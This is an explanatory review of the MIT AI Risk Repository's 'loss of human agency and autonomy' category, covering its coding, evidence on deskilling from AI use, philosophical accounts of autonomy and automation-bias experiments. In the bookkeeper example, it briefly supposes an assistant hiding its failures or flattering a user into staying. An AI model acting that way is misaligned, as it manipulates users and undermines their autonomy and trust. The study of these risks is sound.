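# Loss of human agency and autonomy in the MIT AI Risk Repository

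## What does the Repository mean by loss of human agency and autonomy?

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of the risks that researchers, governments and companies have attributed to artificial intelligence. Its makers gathered these risks from classifications that other people had published ("source frameworks") and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" is subdomain 5.2, within the domain of human-computer interaction. It covers the worry that people will leave important decisions to machines, or that machines will make such decisions without consulting them, and that people will become less able to think, choose or run their own lives.

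Agency is the capacity to make choices and act on them with effect. Autonomy is governing one's life by one's own values and reasons. They usually go together, but a person can lose one and keep the other. Suppose an automated system rejects a woman's benefit claim and she has nobody to appeal to. She knows what she wants but can do nothing about it, so she has lost agency. A man who asks a chatbot where to live and whom to date can still act effectively, but he may not be acting on his own reasons, which would be a loss of autonomy. The Repository defines neither word and puts both kinds of case in the same category.

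### How the Repository came about

The project began at MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with partners at the University of Queensland and elsewhere. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *The AI Risk Repository*. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a large index of academic literature, and seven preprint servers for documents on AI that combined words such as "risk" or "harm" with words such as "framework" or "taxonomy". Adding references, citations and experts' suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these using software that learns from the screeners' decisions and puts the most likely candidates first. They then read 91 in full and kept 43. Experts have since suggested another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified. The database now holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents, up from 777 risks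 when MIT Sloan introduced the first release.

Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications, so they excluded documents that deal with only one category of risk, one sector or one place. This rule excludes any paper solely about deskilling (losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it) or personal autonomy, however good its evidence. The Repository's entries under 5.2 are therefore limited to risks that general lists include.

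Slattery and colleagues then classified each risk in two ways. The Causal Taxonomy classifies a risk by which entity causes it (a human or an AI system), whether the outcome is an expected result of pursuing some goal, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. Each of these three categories also has an "other" option. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of harm, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. They kept the two taxonomies separate because some published frameworks classified causes and others classified harms, and neither kind fitted inside the other.

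### The definition and its parts

The Repository defines 5.2 as people delegating key decisions to AI systems, or AI systems making decisions "that diminish human ...". As a result, people may feel disempowered, lose "the ability to shape a fulfilling life trajectory", or become "cognitively enfeebled".

The two causes differ in who chooses to use the AI. People who delegate decisions to AI make that choice themselves, perhaps without much thought, and can usually change it later. When an employer or a public agency installs a system that makes decisions about other people, those people have not delegated anything. Advice to use AI more thoughtfully may help people who delegate, but it does not help someone whose claim the system has rejected.

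The outcomes differ even more. Feeling disempowered is a state of mind that a survey can measure, but people can feel disempowered when they are not, or feel in charge of choices that a recommendation system has steered. Cognitive enfeeblement concerns ability, which an experimenter can test by taking the machine away and seeing what people can still do. Whether someone has lost the power to shape a fulfilling life is harder to determine, because it depends on what counts as fulfilling and who decides. The definition joins the three with "or", so any one of them is enough to place an entry in the category.

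The supplement to the paper describes the category at greater length, with examples that range from personal choices to the whole economy. Slattery and colleagues grant that delegating to AI can be good, since it saves time and money. They see a risk when delegation is "unconstrained or inappropriate", but they do not say when it becomes so. In their first example, people let AI do their creative and analytical work and lose the habit of doing it themselves. In the second, people consult AI about what to eat, how to spend, which career to follow and which relationships to pursue, and lose their sense of free will. In the third, organisations hand control to AI systems to cut costs or keep up with competitors, until decisions become opaque and hard to challenge and the public feels helpless.

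### Where the category came from

Slattery and colleagues developed their domains using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers take the most suitable existing classification, try to sort all the material with it, and change it wherever the material does not fit. They started with the *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* by Weidinger and colleagues (2022), mostly researchers at DeepMind. One of its six areas was human-computer interaction, which included four risks. An AI system might promote stereotypes by implying a gender or ethnic identity. Users might treat a human-like system as a person, rely on it too much and use it unsafely. Their trust might lead them to give up private information. Human-like conversation might make nudging, deception and manipulation easier.

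The four interaction risks in the 2022 taxonomy do not cover delegation, loss of skill or the direction of a person's life. All four depend on a system that seems human and a user who trusts it. That focus is understandable in a classification of language model risks, but it leaves out people who know exactly what the system is and still let it decide. The taxonomy mentions autonomy separately, under misinformation, because a false belief can interfere with a person's choices.

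Saeri, one of the team, found the gap when trying to sort a first batch of 100 risks. The second version of the taxonomy therefore had a new class called "Delegating essential decisions to AI, causing loss of skills, autonomy, or meaning". The present name replaced this label after another 100 risks had been sorted. The earlier label was clumsier but in some ways more informative, since it included a cause and what people stood to lose. In the final version, skills and meaning appear only in the definition, as enfeeblement and the fulfilling life, and the title now includes "agency", which has no definition of its own. According to the revision notes, the team broadened several labels to cover more than language models, but there is no reason listed for this particular change.

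Saeri sorted the remaining 577 risks of the first release before the team wrote its short definitions. The definition of 5.2 therefore began as a description of the risks already sorted into that class, which helps to explain why it has so many parts.

### What the coding shows

Subdomain 5.2 contains 3% of the risks in the database and appears in 34% of the documents. That puts it near the middle of the 24 subdomains. Unfair discrimination, the most widespread, appears in 63% of documents, and the welfare of AI systems appears in 3%. The figures for cause, intent and timing are easier to interpret when compared with those for the neighbouring subdomain, 5.1, "Overreliance and unsafe use". Overreliance means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants.

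| | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risks | 4% | 3% |
| Share of documents | 33% | 34% |
| Cause: human | 45% | 26% |
| Cause: AI system | 23% | 24% |
| Cause: interaction of the two, or unclear | 32% | 50% |
| Intentional | 12% | 13% |
| Unintentional | 58% | 39% |
| Intent unclear | 30% | 48% |
| After deployment | 88% | 67% |
| Timing spans both phases, or unclear | 12% | 33% |

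Overreliance can be traced to a user who trusts AI too much without meaning any harm, but loss of agency has no such clear cause. No other subdomain has so large a share of entries whose cause is neither plainly human nor plainly AI. In the most common combination, which covers 35% of the entries in 5.2, both the cause and the intent are classified as "other".

These percentages are all consistent with a total of only 46 entries. Each entry is therefore about two percentage points, and the difference between 26% human and 24% AI is one entry.

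Slattery and colleagues name 5.2, along with compromised privacy, overreliance and governance failure, as subdomains whose entries point to both humans and AI systems, and to both intended and unintended results. They suggest that either the literature is more contested and less consistent here, or the risks themselves are more complex. The coding cannot settle which, because "other" as a cause can mean either that a framework attributes the risk to the way people and machines interact or that it doesn't say where the risk comes from. Only the first would be a finding about the risk, since the second is just imprecise writing. The figures may also vary because the category holds several different things.

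### What the source frameworks put into it

The 25 source frameworks with entries in 5.2 make that possibility look likely. Slattery and colleagues take the point about thinking from Nah and colleagues' 2023 review of generative AI and ChatGPT, which is one of the most cited documents in the database. The risk there is that people who hand over work that used to need creativity and analysis become worse at solving problems alone. This is a loss of skill, and it could happen to somebody whose values and plans in life remain entirely their own.

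*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* by Gabriel and colleagues (2024), a long study from Google DeepMind, supplies much of the material on how a person's life goes. That material is about self-actualisation, a person's growth into what they want to be, and the worry is that an assistant could steer someone away from their original aspirations even if their mental abilities don't decline. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes the Repository's records, lists 42 entries under 5.2, seven of them from this study. The coders marked two of the seven as intentional, two as unintentional and three as neither, so the codes vary even within a single framework, as they do across the whole category in the table.

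*Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI* (2023), a paper by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is about handing over control to AI systems rather than personal growth. It also has entries under AI systems that pursue their own goals and under dangerous capabilities, but none under overreliance. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) also write on this larger scale, in an entry on the enfeeblement of humanity. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas*, a much more practical catalogue in the documentation for the company's watsonx software, contributes one entry, which the coders marked as an unintentional risk that arises after deployment.

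The category covers a student's reasoning, an adult's plans, a government's concern about control and a software company's checklist. In each case humans do less of the deciding or thinking than they did before, but the cases otherwise have little in common. Evidence about one may not apply to another. For example, a trial in which students write worse essays after losing access to their chatbot does not show whether a state could take back control of an automated system. Anyone who cites "loss of human agency and autonomy" as a single risk with a single body of evidence therefore needs to specify which of these they mean.

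### The boundary with overreliance

Of the 25 frameworks, 11 also have entries in subdomain 5.1, and the two subdomains are not easy to distinguish. The definition of 5.1 includes compromised autonomy as a possible effect of overreliance.

The clearest case is "Overreliance on AI system undermining user autonomy", an entry from Gipiškis and colleagues' (2024) catalogue of risk sources, which was written to support technical standards for general-purpose AI. Despite the entry's title, the coders placed it in 5.2 rather than in the subdomain called "Overreliance and unsafe use". According to the entry, which PromptRiskDB reproduces under the same title, AI systems can undermine autonomy if they allow for habitual trust "without sufficient exercising of human agency". Over time, a user may come to trust or depend on the system without justification, or take its advice on tasks outside its competence.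 Users who lack confidence or are in emotional distress are more prone to this.

Only the opening clearly belongs to 5.2. Unjustified trust and advice beyond the system's competence are overreliance in the ordinary sense, and the distressed user closely resembles an example in the Repository's account of 5.1, in which someone in a mental health crisis turns to a chatbot for therapy. One test is whether the problem would remain if the system were always right. Trust would then be justified, and no one would be harmed by bad advice. Habitual deference would remain, and a person who never decides anything may have lost something even if every decision turns out well. By that test, about half of the entry belongs to 5.2 and half to 5.1.

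Slattery and colleagues accept that their domains overlap, but they give each risk only the "single most relevant category", so the coders had to choose one for this entry. They went by the harm at the end of the title, autonomy, rather than the cause at the beginning. Either choice would have been reasonable. Someone who wants everything in the Repository on dependence or autonomy would need to read both subdomains, and probably 3.1 on false information as well, since its definition also mentions harm to autonomy.

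### What the counts cannot show

Borderline calls like these matter more because only one reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where that seemed useful. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that duplicate coding would have reduced the risk of bias and error, and that they have not tested whether people outside the team would sort risks the same way. The lack of these checks is probably a small problem for a subdomain with a clear subject, such as cyberattacks and weapons, but a larger one for 5.2.

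The Repository also has no measure of how likely or how bad any risk is. Slattery and colleagues define an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", so an outcome need not be likely to count as a risk. A third of the documents mention loss of agency, which might reflect real danger or might reflect authors reading one another. At least 27 of the 74 documents are themselves reviews of earlier literature, and 32 do not explain in any detail how they compiled their lists, so the 25 mentions represent far fewer than 25 independent judgements. A low count would not be reassuring either, because the typical framework covers only eight of the 24 subdomains.

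The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, shows how much the Repository's entries depend on what authors choose to include. An interim version from 2024 has an entry under overreliance but none under loss of agency. The first full edition, published in January 2025, has no entry in the domain of human-computer interaction. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), too late for the Repository's last round of additions. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give "Risks to human autonomy" its own section as one of two systemic risks, the other being labour markets.

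The 2026 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition covered. It leaves some of those broader concerns to a new United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) also covers autonomy, in one section with flourishing and child safety. Bengio and colleagues' section on autonomy covers automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without adequate checking, and AI companions. But according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the discussion starts with how using AI may change the way people practise and keep their skills.

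## Does relying on AI weaken skills and critical thinking?

The worry about skills starts with cognitive offloading, which means using a tool or other aid to reduce the mental work a task requires. Writing a shopping list is a mild case, and asking a chatbot for a whole essay is a more extreme one. Offloading usually makes the task quicker or improves the result, but people miss the practice when a tool does the work for them. They build skills by attempting things, making mistakes and working out what went wrong, and they keep skills by using them.

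*AI as Teammate* (2026), an article on medical training, argues that each act of delegating to AI may be reasonable even if many of them together erode a skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest that relying on AI may also be self-reinforcing. Once people expect answers in seconds, working alone feels slower and harder, so they ask for help again.

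Offloading can also be harmless. A researcher who lets software format her references may get worse at formatting them, but she can spend the time she saves on her argument. The loss of skill matters only if the tool takes over work that exercises a skill she needs.

### Four possible outcomes

"Weaker skills" can mean several things. People may put in less effort when they use AI but still be able to do the task alone. They may do worse just after losing access to AI. Beginners may never learn the skill, and experts may lose one they had. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls the beginners' problem "never-skilling" and the experts' problem "deskilling", though "deskilling" often covers both. In either case, people who cannot work without AI have less choice about using it, which *Brainrot* (2026) describes as a loss of agency over one's skills.

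These outcomes need different evidence. Researchers can test for worse performance by taking the tool away, but to show that beginners failed to learn, they also need a similar group that practised without it. Lasting loss of skill is the hardest to show, because researchers have to measure the skill before people start using the tool and again well after they stop.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) formally defines a "skilling effect", λₜ, as the quality of people's unaided decisions at time *t*, after repeated help from an algorithm, minus the quality those decisions would have had if people had never received that help. A negative λₜ suggests deskilling and a positive one upskilling. By this definition, students who improve can still show deskilling if they would have improved more without AI.

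### Effort and memory

Earlier tools raised similar concerns. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011), in *Google Effects on Memory*, found that people remembered fewer trivia statements when they expected a computer to save them. Camerer and colleagues (2018) failed to replicate a different experiment from the same paper, which tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. That casts some doubt on the "Google effect" but does not test the memory finding. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual Use of GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory During Self-Guided Navigation*, tested 50 drivers and found worse spatial memory among those who had used GPS more. When 13 of them were retested three years later, those who had used GPS most since the first test had declined most. This is closer to evidence of lasting loss, but the follow-up was small and participants chose how much to use GPS,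 so it cannot show that GPS caused the decline.

Surveys of AI use mostly measure effort. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) asked 319 knowledge workers about their own use of generative AI and found that those with more confidence in it reported less critical thinking. *AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) found that people who used AI frequently tended to have lower critical thinking scores. Both studies rely largely on self-reports, and people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more.

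### When the help disappears

Liu, Christian and colleagues avoided that problem by randomly assigning who got AI. They ran three trials with 1,222 American adults, in online sessions of about 13 to 15 minutes. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Roughly half had a GPT-5 assistant for the first 12. The assistant already had the solutions, so users could get an answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The people who had lost the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who never had it solved 74% and skipped 11%. Since pay did not depend on the score and wrong answers carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

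Part of this gap may come from who was left out of the analysis. The first trial excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but those with AI could pass that test by copying answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only six of the 191 with AI, which probably left more people who were weak at maths in the AI group. The second trial, with 667 people, instead used a pretest without AI. The gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the comparison group, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the third trial, which tested reading comprehension in 201 people, the AI group answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the comparison group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

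The evidence that people perform worse unaided is therefore stronger than the evidence that they persist less. But it doesn't show that the loss lasts, because Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and didn't test them again later. The comparison group had also just practised on the same kind of problem, so the AI group's missed practice could explain much of the difference.

### Learning something new

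*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, reports an experiment on learning over a school term with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam on similar problems without books or laptops.

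The classes differed only in what students used during practice. Some had their books and notes, and others had GPT Base, a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but gave hints instead of answers and drew on teachers' solutions and notes about common mistakes. Practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor than with books. On the exam, the GPT Tutor classes scored about the same as the book classes, which averaged 32 points out of 100. The GPT Base classes scored 17% lower than the book classes, a loss of a little over five points.

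GPT Base gave the right answer only about half the time, so it could have misled students. The working paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tested whether students did worse on exam problems when the chatbot had often made mistakes on the matching practice problems. It concluded that these errors were not the main cause, and that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". Their most common message was "What is the answer?" Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but more accurate answers won't solve the problem if the cause is missed practice. Students also misjudged the effect. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

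Adults can also learn less when they use AI. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin worked with the AI company Anthropic and gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of about 15% (the paper reports 17%). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably helped.

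The AI group did not finish significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. But everyone with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. An employer might accept less learning in return for finished work. That would be harder to justify if the same programmers later had to check code written by AI, because checking code requires the skill in which they were furthest behind the group without AI.

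### Skills that experts already have

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They worked at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from AI-free days in the three months after.

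The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this 6.0-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the fall could be small or very large.

AI may have made the doctors less attentive, but the study was observational, so other changes that winter could also have contributed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. They also warn that rates at the centres that started highest may simply have returned towards their usual level.

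Other figures from the same study make a loss of skill less certain. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that neither the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the system arrived. That drop is not statistically significant after adjustment, but a change in patients or workload could explain lower rates both with and without AI.

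A later trial in Norway did not find deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. The trial measured how often doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres, rather than confirmed adenomas. Experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. Less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. It was 36.3% afterwards, but once the team adjusted for differences between patients, this was not a real change from their rate before AI.

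The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were switching between AI and working alone, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors' worse performance without the tool would not be a lasting loss of skill. But Pedersen's trial had no comparison group, some of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and the results for experienced doctors do not rule out a modest decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

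Pilots faced this problem earlier, with autopilot. Bastani and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which became concerned that pilots relied on autopilot too much and recommended that they use it less. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact even if they rarely practised them, but they had more trouble with the mental tasks involved in manual flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Some skills may therefore fade more than others, and a test of the most visible one could miss the loss.

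### Calculators and AI tutors

Calculators are the obvious precedent for a less gloomy view. Hembree and Dessart (1986), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*, combined 79 studies. Students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally improved at pencil-and-paper work, except in fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold them back. Ellington (2003), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators*, combined 54 studies and found no harm to mathematical skills. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats the record of earlier technologies as a reason to doubt broad claims of deskilling. That is fair, but students using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, and a chatbot can make that decision for them.

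AI can also teach. According to *StudentBench* (2026), earlier tutoring software produced learning results comparable to those of human tutors. The study tested whether tutors based on language models can do the same. Its 2,383 participants, who were preparing for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, each had an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor or no tutoring. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains.

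AI tutors do not always help students learn. GPT Base had hidden instructions to act as a tutor, but the Turkish students who used it still did worse on the exam.

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, found the opposite when instructors built their own AI tools. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics, and the team randomly assigned classes to start immediately or a term later. Some instructors made coaches that asked questions, and others made simulated clients for students to interview. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations in the class-level analysis and 0.32 in the student-level analysis. These estimates are imprecise, and the class-level figure could be as low as 0.02. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to the instructors'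 knowledge of their students, but they could not tell which tools worked because the classes used 33 types.

These trials mostly tested tools designed to improve students' skills. Many people use AI at work to finish tasks, and good results from tutors are little evidence of how that use affects their skills.

### What separates help from harm

How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. In the second fractions trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems when working alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the group that had not used AI. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their programmers and found a similar difference.

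| How the programmers used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on AI to find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
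| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who learned more may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The fractions trial gives a reason to suspect this. People who had the assistant but never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that had no assistant, even though neither group had used one. Similar caution applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment in which later skill depended more on how much reasoning people kept doing themselves than on how often they asked for help.

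The comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor is more convincing because the students didn't choose which one they got. It supports giving hints rather than answers, although GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions. Most instructors in Li and colleagues' trial made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) combined AI help with maths exercises that students had to get right three times in a row. This combination gave the most encouraging results on a delayed test, but they were only marginally significant.

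Making people think first does not always help. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment with 334 university students. Access to an AI tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it throughout did better than those who had to read alone first. The tutor did not replace their reading. A compulsory delay may help only students who would otherwise skip the work.

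Finished work does not show whether the student or programmer who produced it uses AI to practise more or to practise less. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. For most users, a pattern in their practice records associated with AI was correlated with slower growth in skill, but this was not the case for users linked to two elite contests. One possible explanation is that these contests, which test people without AI, select those who use it to practise more and screen out those who use it to practise less. Employers and software companies seldom run such tests. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use make it much easier to see the skills people already have and use than the skills they are failing to form.

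Users may need help noticing the difference, as the Turkish students did. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback on what people's recent chatbot use meant for their own practice. The feedback reduced how much they offloaded to the chatbot. The chatbot could still give full answers, so users could choose whether to do the work themselves.

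## When does leaving decisions to AI cost people their autonomy, and can human oversight prevent it?

People who let a machine decide something have often chosen to, and choosing what to leave to others is part of running one's own life. Patients leave decisions to doctors and taxpayers leave them to accountants, and no one thinks them less free. Philosophers disagree about when delegation starts to reduce a person's autonomy. Some ask whether she would approve of it on reflection. Others also ask what choices she has left and who has power over her.

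### Approving of one's own desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) observes that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone to act that person's will. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has a "second-order volition".

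Frankfurt illustrates this with three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants to be without the desire that moves him. The "wanton" addict may reason well about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be moved by his desire for it. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded. His will is not free, because he would take the drug whatever he wanted his will to be. But Frankfurt holds that he takes it freely, since he has the will he wants.

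Frankfurt was writing about free will and what makes someone a person. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) based autonomy on a similar idea. He considered people autonomous only if they identify with the influences that motivate them and come to do so in a way that meets "procedural constraints". Without these constraints, someone manipulated into both having a desire and approving of it would still count as autonomous. Frankfurt sets no essential restriction on how people form second-order volitions, so his account provides less basis for ruling out such manipulation.

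### Having real options

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that autonomy also depends on a person's circumstances. People need the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to survive. He can decide when to eat and sleep, but little else. He might approve of all these choices and still have almost no say in how his life goes.

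Relational accounts add that people develop and use their autonomy among others, who can support or undermine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* lists excessive deference to other people's wishes among the hard cases. A wife who always does what her husband wants may sincerely approve of this, so her approval is weak evidence of her autonomy.

In *Three Dimensions of Autonomy* (2014), Catriona Mackenzie divides autonomy into self-determination, self-governance and self-authorization. Self-determination requires the freedom and opportunity to make important choices, which people lack when others dominate them. Self-governance requires the skills to make choices that express one's own values. Self-authorization means regarding oneself as entitled to decide and having others recognise that entitlement.

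Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity concerns whether a person's values and reasons are their own, and agency concerns whether they can act on them and have meaningful options. Prunkl uses this distinction to explain why AI policies take different approaches to protecting autonomy. Policies that call for protection from manipulation are mainly about authenticity, while those that stress control over one's own decisions are about agency, and the two aims need different measures.

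### Letting an assistant choose the jobs

Suppose a bookkeeper who is looking for work lets an AI assistant choose which jobs she applies for. At first she tells it what she wants, knows that it sometimes misjudges a vacancy, reads its list every Friday and can stop using it at any time. Six months later she still uses it out of habit. She has stopped reading the list, and she knows so little about the jobs available that she couldn't tell a good choice from a bad one.

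All these philosophers could accept the first arrangement, as long as there are decent jobs to apply for. They might disagree with each other if she could not revoke it. For Dworkin, giving up a later choice can be an autonomous act, as when Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders to untie him. Someone who follows Raz or Mackenzie would ask what options she had left and whether the company behind the assistant now had power over her.

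They disagree more about the second arrangement. Frankfurt would not object to habit alone, since he says people can act on the desires they want to be moved by without any forethought. Much depends on what the bookkeeper thinks of her habit. If she dislikes relying on the assistant but cannot stop, she resembles the unwilling addict. If she has never considered the matter, she is closer to the wanton, at least about her career. If she is glad never to think about jobs again, Frankfurt would say she acts freely. Dworkin would first ask how she came to be glad, and would give her approval less weight if the assistant had hidden its failures or flattered her into staying.

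For Raz and Mackenzie, her contentment would not be enough to make her autonomous, because she has lost some of the ability to judge her options and may no longer see herself as the person who should decide. In Prunkl's terms, she has lost agency even if her values are unchanged. She could also lose authenticity through what Prunkl calls adaptive preference formation, if she gradually came to want whatever kinds of job the assistant kept choosing.

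One objection is that hardly anyone can judge a surgeon's work either, and nobody calls patients unfree for that reason. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) accept a version of this. A programmer who can no longer write code alone may lose autonomy in that task but gain the ability to achieve larger goals. They worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values. Choosing a job involves both, since it depends on how much someone cares about money, free time or useful work. A patient can also get a second opinion, but the bookkeeper no longer knows enough to suspect that she needs one.

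### Following advice without deciding to

Because of automation bias, people can give up their judgement without deciding to, even when they officially keep the final say. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. Their review found both kinds of error in experts and beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent them.

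An experiment with radiologists shows how large errors of commission can be. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

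| Radiologists' experience | Scans graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. The radiologists had a suggestion for every scan, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done alone. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, which is much more often than a hospital would accept. A lower error rate would mean fewer wrong suggestions to follow, but it might give radiologists less reason to check them.

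Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o as well as ordinary reference material. Half the doctors got the model's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases.

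Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These averages include three cases in which neither group's advice was altered, so the difference on the other three was probably larger. Neither training nor the freedom to ignore the model was enough to protect doctors from the flawed advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors would do better without such advice.

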